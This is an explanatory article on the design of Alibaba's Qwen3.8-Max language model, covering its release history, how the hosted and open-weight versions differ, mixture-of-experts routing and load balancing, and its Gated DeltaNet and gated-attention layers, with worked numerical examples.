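# The architecture and design of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max

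## What is Qwen3.8-Max, and which versions of it exist?

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model that the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released in August 2026. It accepts text, images and video and produces text. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion of them to process any one piece of text. In its launch statement, Alibaba (2026) described the model as its largest and most capable to date and presented it as a tool for coding, office work, research and "long-horizon" tasks, which take hours or days and involve many steps.

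The examples in that statement suggest that the model is intended for tasks such as writing a software project from scratch, reviewing legal documents, doing financial research, and turning a 100-hour livestream into a searchable knowledge base. The closest rival at launch was Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, reports that K3 is somewhat larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion in use at a time, and takes the same kinds of input.

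People use the name Qwen3.8-Max for both a hosted model and a downloadable one, which differ in ways that matter to users. Alibaba runs the hosted model on its own servers, and customers reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The downloadable model is a set of files, published as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, that anyone with enough hardware can run.

### The basic terms

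A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Qwen3.8's vocabulary has 248,320 entries, including some filler entries.

The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine the output of this calculation. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. A company that publishes a model's weights is publishing the files that hold these numbers. Qwen includes the parameter counts in its model names, so Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active for each token.

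Qwen3.8 does most of its calculation in a stack of 92 transformer layers, named after the design that nearly all current language models share. The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which passes through the layers in order. Each layer first adds information from earlier tokens to the list, which is how the model can connect a pronoun to the name it refers to. The layer then processes each token's list separately.

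The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It must hold the user's request, any documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and Qwen's recent models also train on images at this stage. Post-training covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Post-training also produces reasoning, or "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer.

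A model on its own only turns input into text. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to their results. To fix a bug, for example, it opens the files, runs the tests and reads the error messages. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions and keeps it working from step to step. Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness, and so is QwenWork, Alibaba's platform for office tasks. A test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together. For one coding benchmark, the Qwen team ran Qwen3.8-Max in two harnesses and reported the higher score.

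### From Qwen3-Next to Qwen4

Qwen3.8-Max descends from two model lines that had little public connection. It takes its architecture from Qwen's open models and its place in the product range from the Max line, which Alibaba had kept closed.

The open line starts with Qwen3-Next, dated 11 September 2025 in the Qwen team's GitHub repository. It combined a sparse mixture of experts, which uses only a small share of the model's parameters for each token, with two mechanisms for carrying information between tokens. Qwen3.5 followed on 16 February 2026. It kept the same general combination and was trained on text and images together. Its largest version had 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Smaller Qwen3.5 models came out over the next two weeks, and two Qwen3.6 models followed in April.

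The Max line began in January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch. Alibaba sold access to these models but did not release their weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* gives that model's size as more than a trillion parameters. Qwen3.7-Max, the direct predecessor of Qwen3.8-Max, was released on 20 May, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026). *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from The Batch, lists the model's parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.7*, calls the model proprietary, and its sample settings allow only text input.

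Nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of Qwen3.8-Max comes from Qwen3.7-Max, but Alibaba does say that the new model builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5. Qwen3.8-Max has about six times as many total parameters as the largest Qwen3.5 model and 5.6 times as many active ones, so the active share barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.0%. Judging by these numbers, it looks much more like an enlarged version of a known design than a new one.

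| Date | Model | Parameters, total / active | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion / 3 billion | public |
| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion / 17 billion | public |
| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | undisclosed | closed |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | public from 12 August, text only |
| 2 September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | no new figures | no release reported |
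| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion / 3 billion | public |

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max on 19 July, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai and three days after the launch of Kimi K3. The API opened on 3 August, though The Batch gives 2 August, probably because it was still 2 August in the United States. The Qwen repository dates the release of the weights to 12 August, while Chinese press reports date it to 13 August.

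Two smaller Qwen3.8 models came out the same month. Qwen3.8-27B, released on 14 August, is small enough to run on a single well-equipped computer. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, followed late in August. Its name is misleading because it has the same version number as the Max model but a newer architecture. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, therefore treated it as a preview of the next generation.

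Alibaba updated the model in September. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, described the new version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, as an upgraded snapshot with extra post-training for coding and office-style work. It named only Alibaba's own services and API as ways to get it, so the public weights are, as far as anyone has reported, still the August ones. Tests of the hosted model run in the autumn may therefore have used a version that nobody can download.

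Qwen4-Max replaced Qwen3.8-Max as the flagship after three and a half months. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alibaba opened a limited preview on 11 November and launched the model five days later. The total stayed at 2.4 trillion parameters. The Qwen team reworked three parts of the architecture and cut the active parameters by a quarter, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the launch post. The team promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models.

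Qwen4-35B-A3B came out on 4 December. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies it as the first open Qwen4 model. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a small model for local use that accepts images and video and has a native context window of more than a million tokens. The downloadable Qwen3.8 model is nearly seventy times its size, but doesn't accept images or video and has a shorter native context window. It remains the only Max model whose weights are public.

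### How the hosted and downloadable models differ

In the model card, the reference page that accompanies the weights, the Qwen team calls Qwen3.8-Max "the official version based on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B with more features". Most of the entries below come from that card, but the "none" reasoning setting comes from The Batch.

| | Hosted model (Qwen3.8-Max) | Downloadable model (Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
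| Image and video input | yes | no, text only |
| Answers without reasoning | yes | no, every answer starts with reasoning |
| Reasoning levels | none, low, medium, xhigh | low, medium, xhigh |
| Context window | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens natively, extensible to 1,010,000 |
| Built-in tools | yes, from Alibaba | none; the user's harness has to supply them |

The weights released on 12 August could not process images, though many accounts credit them with everything in the left-hand column. The mistake is understandable. On 3 August, Alibaba described a model with native vision and a million-token window and said that "model weights" would follow a week later, which implied that they would be the weights of that model. The high place that Alibaba advertised at launch in Vision Arena, a public ranking of models on image tasks, belongs only to the hosted model.

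The downloadable model can run with a million-token window, although The Batch reported that it lacks one. That report is true only of the native setting, the length the model handles without any adjustment. The Qwen team gives 1,010,000 tokens as the extended limit, and its recommended settings for long agent tasks are based on a window of that size. Whoever runs the weights has to switch on the extension and provide the memory for it, while Alibaba has already done both for the hosted model.

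Users cannot turn off reasoning in the downloadable model. This is a smaller matter, but the extra reasoning adds up over many simple requests. For example, if a user wants a one-word label for each of a million customer messages, the model will reason before every label. The lowest effort setting shortens this reasoning but does not remove it.

The downloadable model can use tools if a harness offers them, but for API customers Alibaba supplies and runs a set of built-in tools. *Qwen3.8-Max Just Went GA*, a second-hand summary on thenote.app, counts five of these tools and puts the hosted model's usable context at about 991,000 tokens. The model card has neither figure.

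The model card for the downloadable model lists benchmark results under the heading "Qwen3.8-Max", but the Qwen team does not specify whether it ran those tests on the published files or on the hosted service. The two may well perform alike on text-only tests. However, describing the hosted model as "based on" the downloadable one does not guarantee that both use exactly the same weights for language, and Alibaba has not published anything that would confirm whether they do.

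### What the public evidence consists of

Most of what outsiders know about how the model behaves comes from the Qwen team's launch post of 3 August. The long post includes case studies of multi-day runs and a few paragraphs on reinforcement learning. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) provides an English translation, with a note that Tabbit could not recheck the original. In the post, Alibaba is describing its own product and chose nearly all of the demonstrations.

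The model card and configuration files are better evidence, at least about the model's structure. They give the number of layers, the width of each layer and the number of experts. Software needs these values to load the weights, so users would soon notice an error. Guides from the developers of serving software, such as vLLM and SGLang, add information about hardware and settings. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and other testers have measured the model's performance independently of Alibaba.

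As of early December, Alibaba still seems not to have published a technical report, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's training data, training procedure and the experiments behind its design. The Batch wrote in August that Alibaba had published neither a report nor a model card. It was wrong about the card, which is on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The card asks researchers to cite the launch post for Qwen3.8. In its May post on Qwen3.7-Max, the Qwen team had promised a report on how performance grows with the number of training environments.

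The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (August 2026) describes a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in great detail, with equations, comparisons between trial models, optimizer settings and stress tests of the training process. Some of its components, such as the layers that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, belong to the same family as those in the Max model, so the paper helps to explain how those parts of Max work. Its figures for training cost and its results on stability apply only to Flash-Next. Alibaba has not published an equivalent report for Max, and has not disclosed that model's training data or even the date at which its knowledge ends.

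## How can a model with 2.4 trillion parameters use only 95 billion for each token?

About 98% of the model's parameters are in small networks called experts, and each token uses only about 2% of those parameters. The experts do the second half of each layer's work, processing each token separately. Each of the 92 layers has 512 experts, and an even smaller network called a router picks ten of them for each token. An eleventh, the shared expert, runs for every token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and its sparse form goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017).

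The word "expert" is a little misleading, because any division of labour among the experts comes from training, not from anyone assigning them subjects.

### How a layer routes a token

A token reaches this step as a list of 8,192 numbers, *x*. For each expert, the router stores another list of 8,192 learned numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives that expert's score. A function called softmax then turns the 512 scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer runs the ten experts with the largest shares, multiplies each output by a weight, and adds the results to the output of the shared expert:

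$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W x)$$

Here *W* is the router, *p* holds the shares, *T* is the set of ten chosen experts, and *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*.

Qwen's model card gives the numbers of experts but no formula, so the actual model may differ in some details. The softmax scoring above follows *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Qwen team and two universities. The shared expert and the rescaled weights follow *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026), though Hernanz's models score each expert separately instead of using softmax. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a gate on its shared expert. The Max model may have one too.

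A made-up layer with six experts, of which the router picks two, shows the arithmetic:

| Expert | Score | Share after softmax | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.05 | does not run |
| C | 1.0 | 0.08 | does not run |
| D | −1.0 | 0.01 | does not run |
| E | 0.0 | 0.03 | does not run |
| F | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Suppose the token's list has only two numbers, and that expert F outputs (2, −1), expert A outputs (0, 3) and the shared expert outputs (1, 1). The layer's output is then (1, 1) + 0.73 × (2, −1) + 0.27 × (0, 3), or about (2.46, 1.08). The layer saves computation because experts B to E don't run for this token.

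The next token gets its own scores and may go to different experts. Every layer also has its own router, so the model selects experts 92 times for each token. In all, a token passes through 920 of the 47,104 routed experts.

### Rebuilding the published totals

Alibaba has published the two totals but no breakdown. The dimensions on the model card are enough to reconstruct one.

Each expert has three matrices. Two of them each turn the 8,192 numbers into 2,048, the expert combines the two results entry by entry, and the third turns the combined result back into 8,192 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 = 50.3 million parameters. The model card doesn't give the number of matrices, but with only two per expert the whole model would have about 1.6 trillion parameters instead of the published 2.4 trillion.

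| Part | Calculation | Total (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routed experts | 92 layers × 512 experts (10 active) × 50.3 million | 2,370.8 | 46.3 |
| Shared experts | 92 layers × 50.3 million | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Token-mixing parts | 69 × 438 million + 23 × 419 million | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Embeddings and output head | 2 × 248,320 × 8,192 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Routers | 92 × 512 × 8,192 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
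| **Reconstructed total** | | **2,419.8** | **95.3** |

The token-mixing parts, which carry information between tokens, are Gated DeltaNet in 69 layers and full attention in the other 23. Their row is the least certain because the card gives the number and size of their components but not the size of their output gates. The calculation assumes that each gate is as wide as the output it controls, as in the equations the Qwen team published for Flash-Next. Without the gates, the active total would be 83 billion rather than the published 95 billion, which supports the assumption.

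The embedding table holds a list of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the output head turns the model's final list into scores for the next token. The model looks up only one row of the embedding table per token, so the active total should arguably be 93 billion. Alibaba's figure of 95 billion seems to include the whole table.

Two checks support the reconstruction. First, the same arithmetic gives 396 billion total and 17.3 billion active parameters for the dimensions in Dell's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a copy of that model's card. These are very close to the 397 and 17 billion in the model's name. Second, vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running that model, lists the 16-bit weights as 4.45 tebibytes, or about 2.446 trillion parameters at two bytes each. That is about 27 billion more than the table shows. The difference probably comes from the multi-token prediction module, which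 drafts tokens ahead and is also included in the published files. One extra layer with 512 experts of its own would have about 26 billion parameters, and the module in Flash-Next does have 512 experts.

The router selects only about half of the parameters used for each token. About 49 billion of the 95 billion active parameters are the same for every token, and the router selects the other 46 billion from the 2.37 trillion in the routed experts.

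### Comparison with Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3

The Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's card, which Dell has republished as *Kimi K3*. The last row is calculated from the dimensions on the three cards.

| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 397 billion | 2.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 95 billion | 104 billion |
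| Active share | 4.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Layers with experts | 60 | 92 | 92 |
| Routed experts per layer | 512 | 512 | 896 |
| Routed experts per token | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Parameters per routed expert | 12.6 million | 50.3 million | 33.0 million |

Alibaba made the new model bigger by doubling the length of each token's list and the width of each expert, which made every expert four times as large, and by increasing the number of layers from 60 to 92. It didn't add any experts to a layer. Together, the larger experts and extra layers give about a 6.1-fold increase (4 × 92/60), which is almost exactly the growth in total parameters.

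Moonshot gave K3 more experts and made each one smaller. K3's card lists a "latent" dimension of 3,584 for its experts, half the length of the token's full list, so the experts must work on a compressed version of that list. If they worked on the full list, they would have about 5.4 trillion parameters in total, nearly twice the size of the whole model. With the compressed list they have 2.7 trillion, which fits within the model's total.

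Despite these differences, the two models use a similar number of routed parameters for each token, 46 billion in Qwen and about 49 billion in K3. Test scores cannot show which arrangement is better, because the models also differ in their training data, attention layers and post-training.

### Why use many small experts?

The usual argument for using many small experts is that they can be combined in more ways. Qwen's layer picks 10 of its 512 experts for each token, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. A layer with 256 experts, each twice as wide, that picked five per token would have the same total and active parameters but only about 9 billion combinations. With small experts, a German comment in tax software might use separate experts that respond to German, to code and to legal terms, whereas a few large experts would each have to cover some mixture of these.

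A large number of possible combinations doesn't prove that the model uses them well. Alibaba's best public evidence is on a related question, whether adding experts helps when the number that run stays the same. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reports that this steadily reduced the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as long as the experts shared the work evenly. The model Qwen3-Next therefore has 512 experts, up from 128 in Qwen3, and runs 10 routed experts plus a shared one for each token, where Qwen3 ran 8 routed experts. Qwen3.5 and the Max model have kept those numbers. The post gives no figures for the experiment, and the result is evidence for having more experts, not for making them smaller. NVIDIA credits the Max model's small experts with better specialisation and more efficient routing, but offers no measurements.

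Extra experts may also bring diminishing returns. In an experiment for *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team moved parameters from the experts into a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, keeping the total fixed. Even with half of all parameters in the table, the loss was 1.201, compared with 1.202 with experts alone, and most benchmark scores changed by less than two points. Some of what experts store may be simple enough for a table to hold, which is a reason to interpret expert counts with some caution.

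### Why routers overuse some experts, and how Qwen counters it

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Early in training, some experts score slightly higher by chance, so they process more tokens and get more training. This makes them more useful, so the router scores them even higher. Experts that aren't chosen can't catch up because, as Hernanz explains, the router learns only through the weights of the experts that ran.

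The neglected experts' parameters are then wasted. Overuse also slows the computation, because large models spread their experts over many chips, and the other chips have to wait for the one with the busiest expert. Modern models still have this problem. Hernanz cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, where the busiest expert in the first expert layer received about 12 times its fair share of tokens late in pre-training. In a layer with Qwen's dimensions, where a fair share is 10/512, or about 2%, such an expert would process nearly a quarter of all tokens.

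The standard remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error. In the version that Qiu and colleagues study, it is

$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average share that the router gives it. If a router picks one expert per token, the penalty is 1 when the load is perfectly even and *N* when everything goes to one expert.

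Training software splits each batch of text over many chips, and each chip usually computes *f*ᵢ and the penalty from only its own small portion, the micro-batch. A micro-batch may hold only a few texts, often from the same field. The penalty then pushes the router to spread even a page of code evenly over all experts, which makes experts less likely to specialise in code.

Qiu and colleagues propose counting each expert's tokens over the whole batch instead. In a layer with two experts that picks one per token, one chip might have only code and send all of it to expert A, while another has only novels and sends all of them to expert B. Suppose the router gives the chosen expert an average share of 0.9 in both cases. Calculated on each chip separately, the penalty is 2 × (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8, close to the worst possible value of 2. Over both chips together, each expert receives half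 the tokens, and the penalty falls to 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The experts can therefore specialise without raising the penalty, as long as the batch as a whole splits evenly between them.

The chips only need to exchange one count per expert, which takes little time. When the hardware is too small to process a whole batch at once, the method adds up the counts from successive portions until the next weight update.

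The team tested this on models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. In the largest, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 42.1 to 46.3. The experts also became visibly specialised. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in the code and mathematics samples, whereas with whole-batch balancing many experts handled over 20% of the mathematics tokens. The experts used most for one kind of Chinese text tended to be used heavily for other kinds too, but they hardly overlapped with those used most for code.

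A control experiment supports this explanation. The team calculated the penalty on a random sample from the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. This gave nearly the full benefit, so the gain comes more from the variety of the text than from the less noisy estimate of the load that counting more tokens gives.

With this method, each training step for the largest model took 5.8% longer, mostly because individual chips now had uneven loads. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6% with little loss in quality. Models that switched to whole-batch balancing a tenth of the way through training ended up clearly worse than those that used it from the start, probably because routers settle early. Qwen3-Next addresses the same early phase by normalising the router's starting values, so that no expert begins with a random advantage.

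Earlier Qwen models suggest that Alibaba used this loss for Qwen3.8-Max, but neither the model's card nor its launch post mentions a balancing loss. According to Alibaba Cloud's September 2025 post, Qwen3-Max used the global-batch loss, and the Qwen3-Next post cites the same paper. Hernanz also lists Flash-Next as balanced by a loss. Most other recent open models instead use a bias, a number added to each expert's score that goes down when the expert is too busy and up when it is too idle. Kimi K3 uses a variant of this. Since Qwen3.8-Max reuses the Qwen3.5 architecture without changes (vLLM, 2026), it very likely has some form of balancing loss too. However, the largest model tested in *Demons in the Detail* was less than a fiftieth of its size.

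It is also unclear how Alibaba trained the router. For Flash-Next, the Qwen team trained most weight matrices with Muon, a recent method for turning training errors into weight updates, but used the older AdamW for the router because Muon made it unstable early in training. Hernanz found the reverse in two much smaller models. With Muon on the rest of the network, a router trained with AdamW had less steady loads early in training and gave slightly worse results than one trained with Muon. Those models had at most 108 million active parameters, so they are weak evidence about a model with 95 billion.

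### What sparsity saves and what it does not

Using only 95 billion parameters per token reduces computation. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model needs about 190 billion operations for a token, plus the work of comparing it with earlier tokens. If it used all 2.4 trillion parameters, it would need about 25 times as many. Training also takes less computation for the same reason. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Next, with 3 billion active parameters, matched or slightly beat Qwen3-32B, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, with 9.3% of the training computation. Part of that saving came from a shorter training run, on 15 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens.

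Sparsity does not reduce the memory needed for the weights. NVIDIA's statement that the cost of serving the model follows its active parameters is true only of the computation. All 2.4 trillion parameters must be quickly accessible, because the experts needed for the next token are not known until the router has scored them. If routing were even and random, 100 tokens would use 86% of a layer's experts, and 300 tokens would use more than 99%. Real texts are less random than that, but a server handling hundreds of users at once will still need almost every expert at almost every step.

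## How does the model carry information through a text?

The experts process each token separately, so the first half of each layer has to bring in information about the earlier text. In 23 of Qwen3.8's 92 layers, full attention compares each token with every earlier token. The other 69 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it slightly with each token.

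Qwen's model card lists 23 identical blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. Every fourth layer, including the last, therefore uses full attention.

### Full attention

A full-attention layer calculates three shorter lists of numbers from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. It matches the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, then blends their values according to how well the keys matched:

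$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *t* is the current token, *j* runs over the tokens up to and including it, and *d* is the length of a query. The softmax, which the router also uses, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

Suppose the current token is the third in a text and its scores against the three tokens are 2, 0 and 1. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values were the single numbers 10, 0 and 4, the output would be about 7.6, mostly from the first token.

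The layer runs this calculation in many parallel units called heads. One head might link a verb to its subject while another links a closing bracket to its opening one. Each full-attention layer in Qwen3.8 has 64 query heads of 256 numbers each, but only four heads for keys and values. Each of those four serves 16 query heads, so the layer stores a sixteenth of the keys and values it would need if every query head had its own.

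The formula does not account for word order, because shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the sum. Qwen3.8 therefore uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart two tokens are. The model rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers in each head and leaves the other 192 unrotated, so they can match content at any distance.

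*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes what happened when the Qwen team left RoPE out of a hybrid model, whose Gated DeltaNet layers read tokens in order even without it. The models with and without RoPE looked nearly the same in pre-training, but after post-training the version without it was much more likely to generate text without end.

Full attention gives direct access to every earlier token, however far back. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A head makes about half a million of them for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000. A full-attention layer also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Qwen3.8 avoids both the quadratic growth and the KV cache in three quarters of its layers.

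### How Gated DeltaNet updates its memory

Gated DeltaNet is easiest to understand as a repair of a simpler method, linear attention. Linear attention also uses queries, keys and values, but it stores them all in one matrix, *S*. For each token it multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value, adds the resulting table to *S*, and reads the memory with the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

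If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored under it. However, the layer only adds to the memory. For example, if it stores 3 under a key equal to 1 and later stores 5 under the same key, a query for that key returns their sum, 8, rather than either value.

The delta rule fixes this by first looking up the value already stored under the key, which is 3. It then subtracts 3 from the new value, 5, and adds only the difference, 2, so the memory holds 5.

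Gated DeltaNet adds two gates to the delta rule, both of them numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer calculates afresh for each token. The decay gate, α, shrinks the whole memory before each update, and the write gate, β, sets how much of the error the layer corrects:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde S_{t-1} &= \alpha_t S_{t-1} && \text{decay the memory} \\
e_t &= v_t - \tilde S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t && \text{read the old value and find the error} \\
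S_t &= \tilde S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t e_t^{\top} && \text{write the error} \\
y_t &= S_t^{\top} q_t && \text{read with the query}
\end{aligned}$$

Putting the first two lines into the third gives the update in one step:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The part in brackets erases old content only in the direction of the current key, and the last term writes the new value. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that the delta rule is also one step of gradient descent (the method used to train neural networks) on the squared difference between the stored value and the new one. In that sense, each layer trains a very small model of the text as it processes it.

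The table continues the example, with 3 in memory and 5 as the new value under the same key.

| Decay gate α | Write gate β | Old value after decay | Error | Memory afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.85 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

With β at 1, the decay makes no difference to this key, because the write replaces whatever was left, but it weakens everything else in the memory. If a second key at right angles to the first held the value 7, a decay gate of 0.9 would reduce that value to 6.3, even though the token wrote only to the first key. At a constant gate of 0.99, stored content loses half its strength in 69 tokens, and at 0.999 in about 690. A head therefore needs a gate very close to 1 to hold something for a whole chapter. A single token with a gate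 near 0 can clear the memory, for instance when a new document begins.

The main weakness of the method is that real keys are rarely at right angles. Suppose the memory holds 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), and the layer now stores 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), with both gates at 1. The memory already returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6 for that key, so the layer writes the error of 1.4. The third key now correctly returns 10, but the first returns 5.84 instead of 5, and the second returns 8.12 instead of 7. Keys in Qwen3.8 have 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be at right angles to each other. A long text has far more tokens than that, so some of what the layer stores will get mixed up.

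### What the layer does before and after the update

A Gated DeltaNet layer uses a short convolution to calculate each token's keys, queries and values from that token and the few before it. The convolution blends each number with the corresponding numbers from the preceding tokens. In Hugging Face's code for Qwen3.5, its default width is four, which covers the current token and the three before it. This gives the layer the immediate context, such as the earlier parts of a split word, before it compresses anything. The layer then scales queries and keys to length 1, because a long key could make the delta rule correct the stored value by more than the error.

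The two gates have these formulas:

$$\beta_t = \sigma(W_\beta x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\!\left[-e^{A}\,\text{softplus}(W_\alpha x_t + b)\right]$$

Here *x* is the token's list, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Softplus turns any number into a positive one, so α also stays between 0 and 1. The learned number *A* sets how fast a head tends to forget, and the current token speeds this up or slows it down.

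Each step of the update needs the memory that the previous step left, so running the steps one at a time would make training slow. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which the software cuts the text into chunks, turns the steps within each chunk into a few large matrix multiplications, and passes the memory on only from chunk to chunk. The Qwen team has written its own software for this calculation, called FlashQLA. It runs two to three times as fast as the common implementation when the model processes text, and about twice as fast in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights.

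Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.8-Max has 16 query heads, 16 key heads and 128 value heads, all of which use vectors of 128 numbers. In Hugging Face's code, the layer copies each query and key to eight value heads. Each value head has its own two gates and its own memory, a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A layer's memory therefore holds about 2.1 million numbers, regardless of the text's length.

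Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 16 key heads and 32 value heads as the defaults for Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models. Max has the same number of key heads but four times as many value heads, each with its own memory. The eight value heads that share a key can store more information under it and forget at different speeds. But they don't make similar keys easier to tell apart, so overlapping keys remain a problem.

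After reading the memory, the layer rescales each head's output to a standard size and multiplies it by another gate. It then converts the result back to 8,192 numbers and adds each one to the corresponding number in the token's list.

### The output gate on full attention

Qwen's model card calls the other 23 layers "gated attention" because they too multiply each head's output by a gate before passing it on. The gate depends on the current token. If the gate width in the previous section's parameter count is correct, Max's gate has 64 × 256 = 16,384 values per layer, one for each number the heads produce.

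The design comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares over 30 variants, most of them on a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. The team tried gates in five places and also tried adding attention heads or experts instead. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

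| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 million | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate on the values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate on the heads' outputs, one value per number | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |
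| Gate on the heads' outputs, one value per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate after the final output matrix | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The version with one gate value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, yet it performs better than both the version with 16 extra query heads and the one with four extra experts. The gate's benefit therefore can't come mainly from making the model bigger.

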